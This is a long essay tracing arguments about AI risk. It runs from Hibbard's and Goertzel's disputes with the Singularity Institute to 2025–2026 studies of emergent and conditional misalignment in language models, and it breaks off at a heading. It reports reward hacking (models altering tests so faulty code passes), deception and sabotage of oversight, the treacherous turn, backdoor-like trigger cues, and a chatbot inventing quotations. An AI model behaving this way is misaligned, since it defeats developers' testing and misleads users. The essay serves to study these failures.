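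This reply answers the crude version of the objection, but misses Powell's distinction. A woman might refuse an operation that would leave her permanently content with whatever she had. Someone who cared about what she wanted would accept her refusal. Hibbard's machine would treat it as evidence that she was unhappy at the moment, and weigh that against decades of satisfaction afterwards. After the operation she might work, love and talk intelligently, and sincerely say that she was glad of it. She would then show every sign that Hibbard had listed, because the machine had changed her.

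### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard (2012) reached the same conclusion six years later. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), he wrote that an AI given the reward he had proposed would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He called this one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had described in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011. He still maintained that the smiley-face argument was wrong, but said that admitting the "true error" made it moot. The distinction is reasonable, because Yudkowsky had argued that the machine might mistake something else for human happiness, while the error Hibbard admitted arises even if the machine recognises human happiness perfectly.

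Hibbard described his replacement design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper from the same year. He started from the dilemma that a machine needs to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but needs to know human values before it is safe to make it powerful. He proposed to split the work between two machines. The first observes people as they talk with many separate AIs of roughly human ability, builds a model of the world that includes each person's values, reports the model and does nothing else. The second acts, using the model to judge what it should do.

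To remove the reason for changing people, Hibbard altered whose opinion counts. The obvious way to score a possible future is to ask how satisfied each person would be with it *at that time*. He instead scored it by the values each person has *now*, when the second machine starts work. In simplified notation, the machine maximises the average over all people of

*f*(*u*_now(life later)),

where *u*_now is a person's present way of rating lives, from 0 to 1, and *f* gives extra weight to improvements for those whose ratings are low.

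As a made-up example, suppose the woman who refuses the operation would rate a life the machine had improved by ordinary means 0.7 now and 0.8 once she was living it. She would rate life after the operation 0.1 now and 1.0 once she had undergone it. A machine that used her later ratings would operate, because 1.0 is higher than 0.8, while one that used her present ratings would leave her mind alone, because 0.7 is higher than 0.1. Hibbard counted only people alive at the start for a similar reason, since the machine could otherwise create new people who were easy to please.

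The design does remove that incentive, but it has drawbacks. People change their values for good reasons as well as bad, and a machine that judged the whole future by the values of 2012 would hold later generations to those values. Hibbard therefore considered having the machine relearn people's values at intervals. But a machine that expects to do this has an incentive to influence people's values beforehand, so that the values it learns later match its current ones. The first stage also depends on a supply of "safe, human-level" AIs to talk with people, which assumes that somebody has already solved a smaller version of the problem. And Hibbard's proof that the watching machine can compute its model relies on searching through every program up to a certain length, which shows that the task is finite but not that any real computer could do it.

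Hibbard's opinion of the politics changed much less. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, April 2012), he argued with Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute, over which problem was worse. Hibbard thought that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity was intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn them but replied that "capability does not imply motivation", as Yudkowsky had argued in 2006. Hibbard was less worried about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that accurately learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everyone else on their behalf.

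The institute gave *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* its prize for the best safety paper at that year's AGI conference. Hibbard (2019) claimed some vindication in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* after the AI researcher Stuart Russell published similar ideas. The prize-winning formula still has the political problem, because the machine averages over an explicit list of people that its designers draw up.

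## 2000–2012: AGI builders who remained unconvinced

Hibbard criticized the Singularity Institute's plans but agreed that AI would probably end in disaster if nobody took special care. Ben Goertzel disagreed, though he worked with the institute for years. He had more at stake than most doubters because he was trying to build an AGI himself, and some of the institute's supporters told him he would kill everyone if he succeeded.

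### A friendly disagreement

On 24 October 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that Goertzel had read "Coding a Transhuman AI" and was discussing Friendly AI with him on SL4. According to Yudkowsky, Goertzel imagined a superhuman AI that slowly grew more intelligent while still working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. By 2003, when Goertzel forecast a "semi-hard" takeoff, he had moved partway towards Yudkowsky's view.

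In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente paid for the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though he later said he never directed any of its research except OpenCog. When the institute lost interest in the project, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

In 2010 Goertzel wrote about his AGI work on his blog, and many supporters of the Singularity Institute commented that they hoped the work would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure that an AGI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied on 29 October with an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which the IEET also published.

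### The Scary Idea

Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that work towards advanced AGI is highly likely to end the human race against its will, unless it starts from a design for a "provably non-dangerous" AGI. He complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant, since a proof about a real machine is only as reliable as its assumptions about the world. He accepted that an AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, as could nanotechnology, biotechnology and specialised AI programs, but he objected to the claim that an AGI was "highly likely" to do so.

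He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but found no clear argument for the idea, so he put one together from four claims he had come across in discussions and online.

| Claim | Goertzel's response |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence may tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings |
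| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly lose its respect for them | Doubtful, because human values have always changed and already take many forms |
| Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it | Possible, but he could not estimate the odds, and very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human |
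| A hard takeoff will very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist, unless its design was provably Friendly | Unknown, because it depends on features of the AGI that researchers have yet to identify by experiment |

Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted the premises.

History supports Goertzel's answer about values only up to a point. Roman crowds enjoyed watching men kill each other, and most modern people would not, but the Romans also disliked pain, loved their children and grew bored with endless repetition, as people do now. All this variation occurred among people with human brains. A machine might have most human values but lack one that every human society has had, and there is no historical example of what would happen then. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel*, the page about his essay on the community blog LessWrong, also thought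 that he had misdescribed the worry. The commenter thought the main problem was that programmers would find it hard to give a machine even roughly human values, would underestimate the difficulty and would settle for something crude.

Goertzel's argument, unlike Hanson's, did not depend on a slow takeoff. He expected progress to be gradual until a hard takeoff became possible, which would give people time to study weaker AGIs first. That time would be useful only if the behaviour of weak AGIs helped to predict that of strong ones.

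He gave no argument that intelligence brings a sense of connection with other beings, and said he was no more certain of it than of the opposite. One LessWrong participant suggested a less mystical reason for a superior AI to cooperate with people, the economic law of comparative advantage. For example, suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 computer chips or do 100 repairs, while a person can make one chip or do ten repairs. For each repair, the AI gives up a chip it could have made, but the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the AI gives the person half a chip for each repair, both gain, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

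Others replied that the law of comparative advantage compares trading with people to leaving them alone. An AI that could turn people and their farmland into more chip factories might gain more from doing that than from either. It might also lose more by waiting for such slow partners than it gained from their work.

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Physicists might revise the laws the proof relied on, and people might never manage to turn everyday ideas of safety into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources had to be somewhat unpredictable. His theoretical design, GOLEM, might keep its original goals while rewriting itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

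These are good reasons to doubt the institute's remedy, but they don't show that AGI would be any safer. If the Scary Idea were true and it were impossible to prove an AGI safe, nobody should build one. Goertzel thought people would not voluntarily stop developing technology, whatever the arguments.

### Possible, likely and almost certain

Goertzel complained that people at the institute made an extreme claim and then retreated to a mild one. He gave an example in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange with the institute's new director. In 2010, Muehlhauser's colleague Anna Salamon had given a guest lecture to a class Goertzel co-taught at Rutgers University. As Goertzel remembered it, she said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he challenged her reasons, she answered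 that he must at least admit the risk was not zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry.

The claim that extinction is nearly certain is a reason to stop building AGI, while the claim that the risk is above zero is a reason to be careful. The made-up percentages below show how someone could arrive at either view. After the first row, each percentage is conditional on the earlier rows being true.

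| Premise | Alarmed | Undecided | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI becomes too powerful to stop | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Its values differ from people's in ways that matter | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| People do not survive | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| **All three** | **81%** | **25%** | **4.5%** |

The doubtful person would be right that extinction is possible but wrong to call it likely. The table also leaves out other kinds of disaster, such as "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction, which worried Goertzel much more than hard takeoffs did.

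Those who wanted more safety work could reply that 4.5% is still a terrible risk. About seven billion people were alive in 2010, so a 4.5% chance of everyone dying amounts to 315 million expected deaths. A research programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save about three million lives in expectation, more than enough to justify paying some researchers.

But Goertzel pointed out that people would also die because of delay, since an advanced AGI could help cure diseases. He joked that anyone who avoided building a beneficial AGI out of speculative fears was killing his grandmother. About 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year. If a safe AGI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, an assumption very favourable to Goertzel, postponing it by a year would lead to 55 million deaths, or about 0.8% of the people alive. The delay would be worthwhile for the people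 alive at the time if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Anyone who also cared about future generations would accept a year's delay for a smaller reduction. Nobody knew how much a year of safety work would lower the risk.

A LessWrong participant warned against treating ignorance as a reason to spend more. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued, about climate change, that when people are unsure of their probability estimates, the expected cost of a catastrophe may be infinite. His critic Jim Manzi objected that by this logic someone who knew nothing should spend everything on the least understood risk. Another participant called the talk of uncertainty a red herring. For anyone who gives future people equal weight, even a small chance of extinction outweighs large costs today, but several such risks compete for the same money. The case for work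 on AI therefore requires some reason to think it would reduce the danger more than the same effort spent on, say, asteroids.

### Minds that people design and teach

By Goertzel's account, when he asked Salamon for an argument, she said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds had effectively no chance of being friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human way of thinking, raise it in a caring way, and make it part of society. In *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, he added that the AGI's descendants would not be random either, because each would start from an earlier system and be shaped by its dealings with people and the physical world.

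He was right that the argument from random minds fails as it stands. A random string of letters is almost never a sentence, but we can't infer from this how often a writer produces one.

However, design and teaching may narrow the choice too little. Suppose, for illustration, that one possible mind in a billion is safe, and that good design and teaching leave only a millionth of the possibilities, including every safe one. Then one in a thousand of the remaining minds is safe. If the builders can only pick at random among those, they fail 99.9% of the time, even though they aren't picking at random from all possible minds. If their methods leave only two minds in every billion, one of them safe, they fail half the time.

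One LessWrong participant claimed that the target was so small that anything less than a proof left almost no chance of hitting it. That assumes the target is small, which defenders of the Scary Idea needed to show. Its size depends on how closely an AGI's values must match people's, so the argument from random minds depends on the claim that values are fragile, which Goertzel rejected.

His own plan relied heavily on teaching. He expected a new OpenCog system to resemble a childlike idiot savant and to learn about the world and people roughly as children do. A commenter on the essay objected that what anyone can teach a mind depends on the mind. Tigers sometimes bite off the arms of people who have cared for them for years. Parents also start with an advantage, because children are born able to feel affection and want approval. The makers of an AGI would have to supply something equivalent.

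Goertzel also wanted his AGI to choose its actions rationally from its goals much more consistently than people do. Billy Brown had expected the same single-mindedness of AIs in 1998, and it makes bad goals more dangerous. Goertzel thought that an OpenCog system's explicit goals would guide its behaviour alongside other processes, but he described the system as far more goal-driven than any human being.

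In 2015 he made a concession that weakens his case further. He listed six beliefs he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and tended to agree with the first four. The fourth was that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals will probably stop pursuing them if it can modify itself freely. He partly agreed with the fifth, that a self-modifying superintelligence will most likely have goals with little relation to human values. He mainly rejected the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race.

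If friendly goals probably don't last, an AGI's good upbringing can't be the main reason to expect people to survive. Goertzel had to hope that its later goals would still allow them to. He suggested that very advanced AGIs might leave for somewhere people can't detect, and said people could no more predict this than ants can predict what human settlers will do to their colonies. That is a fair answer to someone who claims to be almost certain of disaster, but it gives no reason to expect safety.

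### Can a superintelligence have a stupid goal?

In their dialogue from January to March 2012, Muehlhauser began by listing points on which he and Goertzel seemed to agree, including that AGI was likely that century, that it might destroy humanity and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Goertzel did not dispute the list. They disagreed about a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of human goals. He thought the machine would probably keep it, for the reasons Omohundro had given.

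Goertzel's better argument was that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind may have to do much of its work through processes that need less computation and that it doesn't deliberately control. As those processes interact with the world, they could gradually change the mind's goals. He suspected that they would lead a highly intelligent system away from goals like the Mickey Mouse one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the institute had none that such a machine was possible either. His suggestion is a plausible reason to expect goals to be unstable, but the same processes may change good goals as well as bad ones, and he did not explain why the changes should favour people.

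He also rejected Omohundro's basic drives, because he thought the argument applied only to separate AIs competing for resources. Omohundro's chess robot is a counterexample, because it has a reason to resist being switched off even if it is the only AI in the world. Three years later, Goertzel argued that the winners of a contest between AGIs would probably be those that built the most powerful successors, without caring whether the successors shared their goals. If so, competition would not help preserve the effects of a caring upbringing.

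Pei Wang, a computer scientist who was also trying to build an AGI, had a dialogue with Muehlhauser in April 2012. He too put more weight on experience and education than on fixed goals. Experience can give people new goals. A girl who practises the piano to please her parents, for example, may come to love music and keep playing for its own sake. If an AGI's goals develop in a similar way, a proof about its first goals reveals little about its later ones, and its teachers may matter more than its programmers. But its safety then depends on how their lessons affect it, which nobody had been able to observe in a machine.

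One reader of the Goertzel dialogue thought the two camps had different machines in mind. The institute's circle pictured an AGI as a program that calculates how best to achieve something, while Goertzel pictured it as partly like a person. Paperclips and Mickey Mouse fit the first picture and upbringing fits the second, which would explain why each side found the other's examples irrelevant.

Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. He did not insist on mathematics. His model was a paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers carefully set out the case for the Singularity step by step. On LessWrong in 2010, the closest anyone could offer was Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk, but a critic complained that nothing in its 44 pages much resembled the argument Goertzel wanted.

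Muehlhauser largely granted the complaint. He said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to work through the argument formally and write up whatever he ended up believing. A reader thought this strange, because the argument seemed simple: an AI that takes off gains godlike power, its goals become fixed as it does, and the result is horrible unless those goals include everything people value. This version is clear, but it only asserts the two points Goertzel disputed, that goals become fixed and that values are fragile.

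The Scary Idea can be true without a written argument, but the lack of one makes it hard to justify telling someone that his work will almost certainly kill everyone. Goertzel's appeal to other experts was not very strong either. In 2010 he named Hanson, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as well-informed people who did not accept the idea, but by 2015 he was describing Bostrom's book as a more rigorous presentation of it.

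### Theory before there is anything to test

Goertzel and Wang questioned premises about how an AGI's goals would develop, and Hanson questioned whether takeoff would be sudden. Goertzel also objected to the institute's certainty, an objection someone could share while thinking each premise was probably true. Others accepted that the danger might be real but doubted that theory could reduce it before anyone had a working AGI to study.

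Goertzel shared that doubt. He wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Once this work had produced a solid theory, humanity could decide whether to go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technology. He later suggested using weak AIs to investigate what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Such experiments might reveal what makes deception more likely, but an AI too simple to plan a deception will pass the test for that reason alone.

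LessWrong participants disagreed about whether testing an AGI was safe. One argued that software nearly always has bugs in the parts its makers have not tested, and that in a self-improving AGI those parts might include "not killing us all". Some concluded that developers should prove a design safe before running it at all. A critic found it absurd to think people could build an intelligent machine but not a test environment able to contain it.

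Another participant thought that too much rigour could be as dangerous as too little, because a less careful team would finish first. Someone else proposed a compromise in which developers would prevent a few dozen AGIs, with IQs of about 180 to 220, from improving themselves and have them design a provably friendly successor. People would then check the proof, which is usually easier than finding one. They would still have to judge whether the proof was about the right goal, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could state that goal precisely.

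GiveWell (2010), an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, accepted in June of that year that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and regretted that many people laughed off the subject. But it did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed the question by phone on 10 May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, who valued the institute's work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited a paraphrased transcript and agreed to publish it with the emails that followed.

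Tallinn put the probability that an AGI disaster would kill people now alive "in double digits", meaning at least 10%. He compared working on the problem to looking for a cure for one's own terminal disease, and later to defusing a bomb. Amodei wondered whether the whole "defusing a bomb" framework was wrong. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected. The actions people associated with defusing it might even be the ones most likely to set it off.

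This doubt is harder to answer than an objection to one premise. Someone who thinks the categories are wrong can't enter a probability in a table like the one above. But the doubt isn't reassuring, because someone who can't describe the danger also can't rule out that building an AGI would cause it.

Karnofsky was willing to suppose that AGI was dangerous, like a bomb. But he thought that people who knew nothing about bombs might have no useful advice for a bomb squad that had yet to arrive, and should work on something else. He compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that even if it was too early to build safety tools, doing nothing was much worse.

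In the emails, Karnofsky described a "Google Maps AGI" that he thought would make the institute's work irrelevant. It would work out what its user wanted, use a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of each possible action, score the outcomes, and display the best plan along with its likely consequences. Karnofsky expected it to be safe because it would only give reports, much as Google Maps recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Brown had instead relied on limiting what his tool could do.

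Tallinn replied that a very short program could turn this adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and then doing it. For example, the program could ask which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Developers would also be tempted to ask it how to improve its own code. Karnofsky accepted that such a program was probably easy to write, but he expected the owners not to use an unsafe one, because they could get what they wanted without it. He was more afraid of a greedy owner who asked for superweapons and would have no use for research on Friendliness. Goertzel and Hibbard had similar fears about the people who would control AI.

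On 24 June Tallinn said he understood Karnofsky to believe that the first AGI would almost certainly be an adviser of this kind, *and* would have no harmful side effects, *and* would not help anyone build a different kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this less than a 10% chance just because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position. He thought it more likely that specialised AI tools would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI, for example by doing philosophy better than people can.

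Tallinn's rule applies to alarming forecasts as well as reassuring ones, but either outcome could happen in several ways. An AGI might do no great harm because it only gives advice, because better tools help people prepare for it, or because its teachers succeed. It might cause a catastrophe because it escapes control or because its owner uses it to take over the world. To estimate the total chance of catastrophe, Tallinn and Karnofsky would have needed a fairly complete list of these ways, with a probability for each, and neither had one.

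## 2012–2026: the disputed premises and the AI systems that were built

In 2012 Goertzel wanted to settle the argument by building early AGIs and studying how they behaved, but nobody had built one. About ten years later, anyone with an internet connection could talk to a program that discussed almost any subject and followed instructions in plain English. Such programs are relevant to all four premises of the argument for danger, but they don't test it cleanly because they differ from every machine the debaters had in mind.

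### Machines made from human text

The leading AI systems are language models or have one at their core. To make one, developers train a large neural network to predict the next word in a very large collection of human writing. They then fine-tune it, training it further on chosen examples or with rewards, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

The debaters had imagined a seed AI that rewrites its own code, a population of programs bred for friendliness, a machine rewarded for human happiness, and a digital child, but none of their plans began with a machine that learned to imitate people's writing.

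This makes "default" even harder to define. Predicting text isn't safety work, but it gives a network human concepts such as honesty and cruelty before anyone tries to make it safe. Fine-tuning is partly safety work, but it also makes the product useful to customers, few of whom want an assistant that insults them or ignores the question. So no leading system is a clear example of an AGI built without special effort to make it safe. Bad behavior in these systems is somewhat stronger evidence about the default than good behavior, because developers try to prevent bad behavior, and their efforts may explain the good behavior.

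### Knowing what people value

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett's LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* started a long dispute about what language models imply for the early arguments. Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 should make three people at MIRI more optimistic: Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of the institute.

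Barnett distinguished between an AI understanding human values, people having an explicit way to score outcomes that matches ordinary human judgement, and an AI caring about getting a high score. He called the second of these solving the "value identification" problem. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he claimed that MIRI had also described value identification as hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving it. GPT-4 gives its verdict when asked, in words that people can check, whereas a machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or keep silent.

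He had some good evidence about what MIRI used to say. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early, before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

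Yudkowsky replied that the issue had always been motivation. He added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an old essay about someone who wishes for his mother to be out of a building and gets his wish in a horrible way. In the note, he denied ever expecting a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the essay's example was not about an AI and was meant to show that human values contain a lot of detail, which matters because the builders have to get all of it into what the AI *wants*.

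The record supports him on the question of understanding. In 2006 he told Hibbard that any machine could tell a smiley face from a human smile and might still value both. But Barnett had not accused him of getting this wrong, and had said so in the post. A later reviewer of the post thought Barnett had noticed a real change: people in the community used to think that only a superintelligence could put human values into a usable form, and that it would kill everyone first, but by 2023 a correctly trained language model could do it approximately without killing anyone.

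It is less clear how much the change helps. A scoring method that works for everyday questions may fail when a powerful planner searches for the highest score, even if the method is as reliable as a sensible person. Suppose that one plan in a million is dreadful but the method rates it excellent. A person choosing among ten plans will meet such a plan about once in 100,000 choices. A machine that searches a billion plans will meet about a thousand of them, and it will pick one if they are rated above the correctly rated plans.

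Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and pointed out that Yudkowsky said he was asking only for an AI that would not kill everyone. Barnett also used "human values" to mean the answers people give when asked, while the MIRI side often used it to mean what people would want after far more knowledge and reflection, as in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. GPT-4 can give the answers Barnett meant, but nobody knows how to check an answer about what people would want after that much reflection.

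One participant objected that a short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, which nobody would call progress. Another answered that a stranger is slow and could not follow a superintelligence's plans, whereas a language model can be part of the machine that makes them. This answer is the more hopeful reading of Barnett's evidence. The early debaters expected builders to specify values before the machine could understand them, but builders can now start with a machine that already has the concepts and try to make it act on them.

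A year later Barnett strengthened his claim by restating it in terms of behaviour. He wrote that people around 2015 had expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, while language models usually do what the user meant. This supports the best version of the old objection to the paperclip story, that makers who test their product will keep the version that acts on what people mean. The makers did keep that version, and it mostly works. But the model may have learned to produce what its testers approve of, which may differ from what they want in situations they have not tested.

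### One bad lesson

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training could change a model's behavior in areas the training didn't cover. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. In later conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

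The result resembles Yudkowsky's lists of smiling faces. Every training example fitted both "write insecure code" and "harm the person who asks", so the examples could not determine which rule the network would learn. The result also supports the premise that intelligence does not by itself fix goals, since a few thousand examples turned much the same knowledge to a different use. But the broader rule was recognisably human. The network behaved like a villain, a character that appears often in its training text, rather than acquiring a preference that nobody has a word for.

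OpenAI researchers soon found the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, while those trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which makes dangerous training data harder to spot by reading it.

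The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without giving it examples of them. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues took the result as a sign that misbehaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it. They compared the network's internal activity before and after training, and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

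### A model without safety training

The same OpenAI study contains some of the best evidence for good behaviour by default. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, whose developers had trained it to answer every request and had removed the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous ones. Before the researchers trained it on bad advice, this model scored 7% on their measure of misalignment. The failures came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general tendency towards malice.

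This result should surprise someone who expects an AI without safety training to be hostile, but the early argument for danger never depended on hostility. The test measured something close to hostility, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They did not count an answer that merely expressed a wish for more power, which was Omohundro's main worry. The prompts were also chat questions, which gave the model no opportunity to acquire anything.

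The helpful-only model is not a pure default either, since its developers still trained it to be useful to people. But the result suggests that human text and training in helpfulness are enough to produce mostly decent answers. Further training could undo some of that decency. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers, the helpful-only version of another model, o3-mini, became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. When they trained on written examples of bad advice instead, safety training made no meaningful difference.

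Wang and colleagues also reported a result that looked even more encouraging. Training on about 200 ordinary good answers was enough to remove the misalignment they could measure in a model that had gone wrong after learning insecure code. If a developer can undo the damage with so little training, normal testing and correction should catch most failures.

### Repairs that only seem to work

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked at such repairs more closely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good, helpful answers, then asked each model eight general questions 100 times. They ran the test with the questions alone and again with an added instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as text in the programming language Python, a format that resembles the insecure code.

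| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A tester who asked only the plain questions would have passed all of these models. Training on good answers *after* the insecure code had the same weakness. Even after 10,000 good examples, fifty times as many as Wang and colleagues had needed, the models still misbehaved when the prompt contained a hint of code.

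The cue can also be a non-technical topic, such as fishing. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when someone wrote that they felt bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. When asked for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

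They also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the trainers tell the model that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise, so that it is less likely to take on the role of a bad character. This prevented misalignment on plain questions, but the permission could then trigger it, as could harmless instructions with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the models learned from answers they had written themselves or from examples that included reasoning.

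These experiments are small and artificial, and no company deliberately trains its assistant on poisonous recipes. Most answers were acceptable even with the cue, and the repairs reduced the rate of bad ones. But the experiments bear directly on the fourth premise, that ordinary development does not reliably produce safe goals. Developers who test and correct a product see only the behaviour their tests bring out. Molloy's breeder had the same problem in 2000 with AIs that pretended to be friendly. The model in these experiments has learned to behave differently in circumstances the tester has not thought of, which it can do without pretending.

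### Can developers see it coming?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is predictable, which would make it much less alarming to developers than a failure that occurs at random. They represented each test question and each set of harmful training data by the activity it produced in a network before any harmful training, then measured the distance between them. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the model answered it after that training. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. For models that had not received the harmful training, it was only −0.07.

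The figure is a little high because Li and colleagues reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, but they found the same pattern across many layers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning helps to predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no convincing case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere.

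Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil personality. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. A change of personality should not depend so heavily on format. In one of the models they tested, the internal change caused by bad medical advice was also almost unrelated to the one caused by insecure code. Removing the insecure-code change from the model that had learned bad medical advice made its behavior worse.

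This conflicts with OpenAI's explanation, in which one toxic persona accounts for much of the misbehaviour. The two groups studied different networks with different methods, so both may be partly right. The disagreement matters for safety because a developer can look for a single persona and suppress it, but if each kind of bad data leaves its own trace, the developer has to know which data to worry about.

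### Cheating for a reward

Models can also go wrong through *reward hacking*, in which they earn a high score without doing the task, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Wang and colleagues found that models which learned to do this on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Other experiments did produce broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found a model that still misbehaved in some contexts after further training had made it look safe.

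An engineer might blame reward hacking on a badly written test and fix the test. Hibbard and Yudkowsky would both have called it a misdirected goal, because the model does what earns the score and not what the trainers wanted. Both descriptions can be true, since the bad test is what misdirects the goal. But the engineer's description leaves out deception. If cheating on one test makes a model more willing to mislead its supervisors on others, fixing that test afterwards may not be enough.

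A smaller, everyday case divides people in the same way. A user asks a chatbot for quotations from a scanned document it can't read, and it invents exactly the quotations the user hoped for. Some people regard this as a malfunction, similar to a patient with memory loss filling in the gaps. Others point out that the inventions are the answers that would have earned approval if they had been real, rather than random errors. People can worry about this second explanation without attributing malice to the chatbot.

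### Do the goals have no limit?

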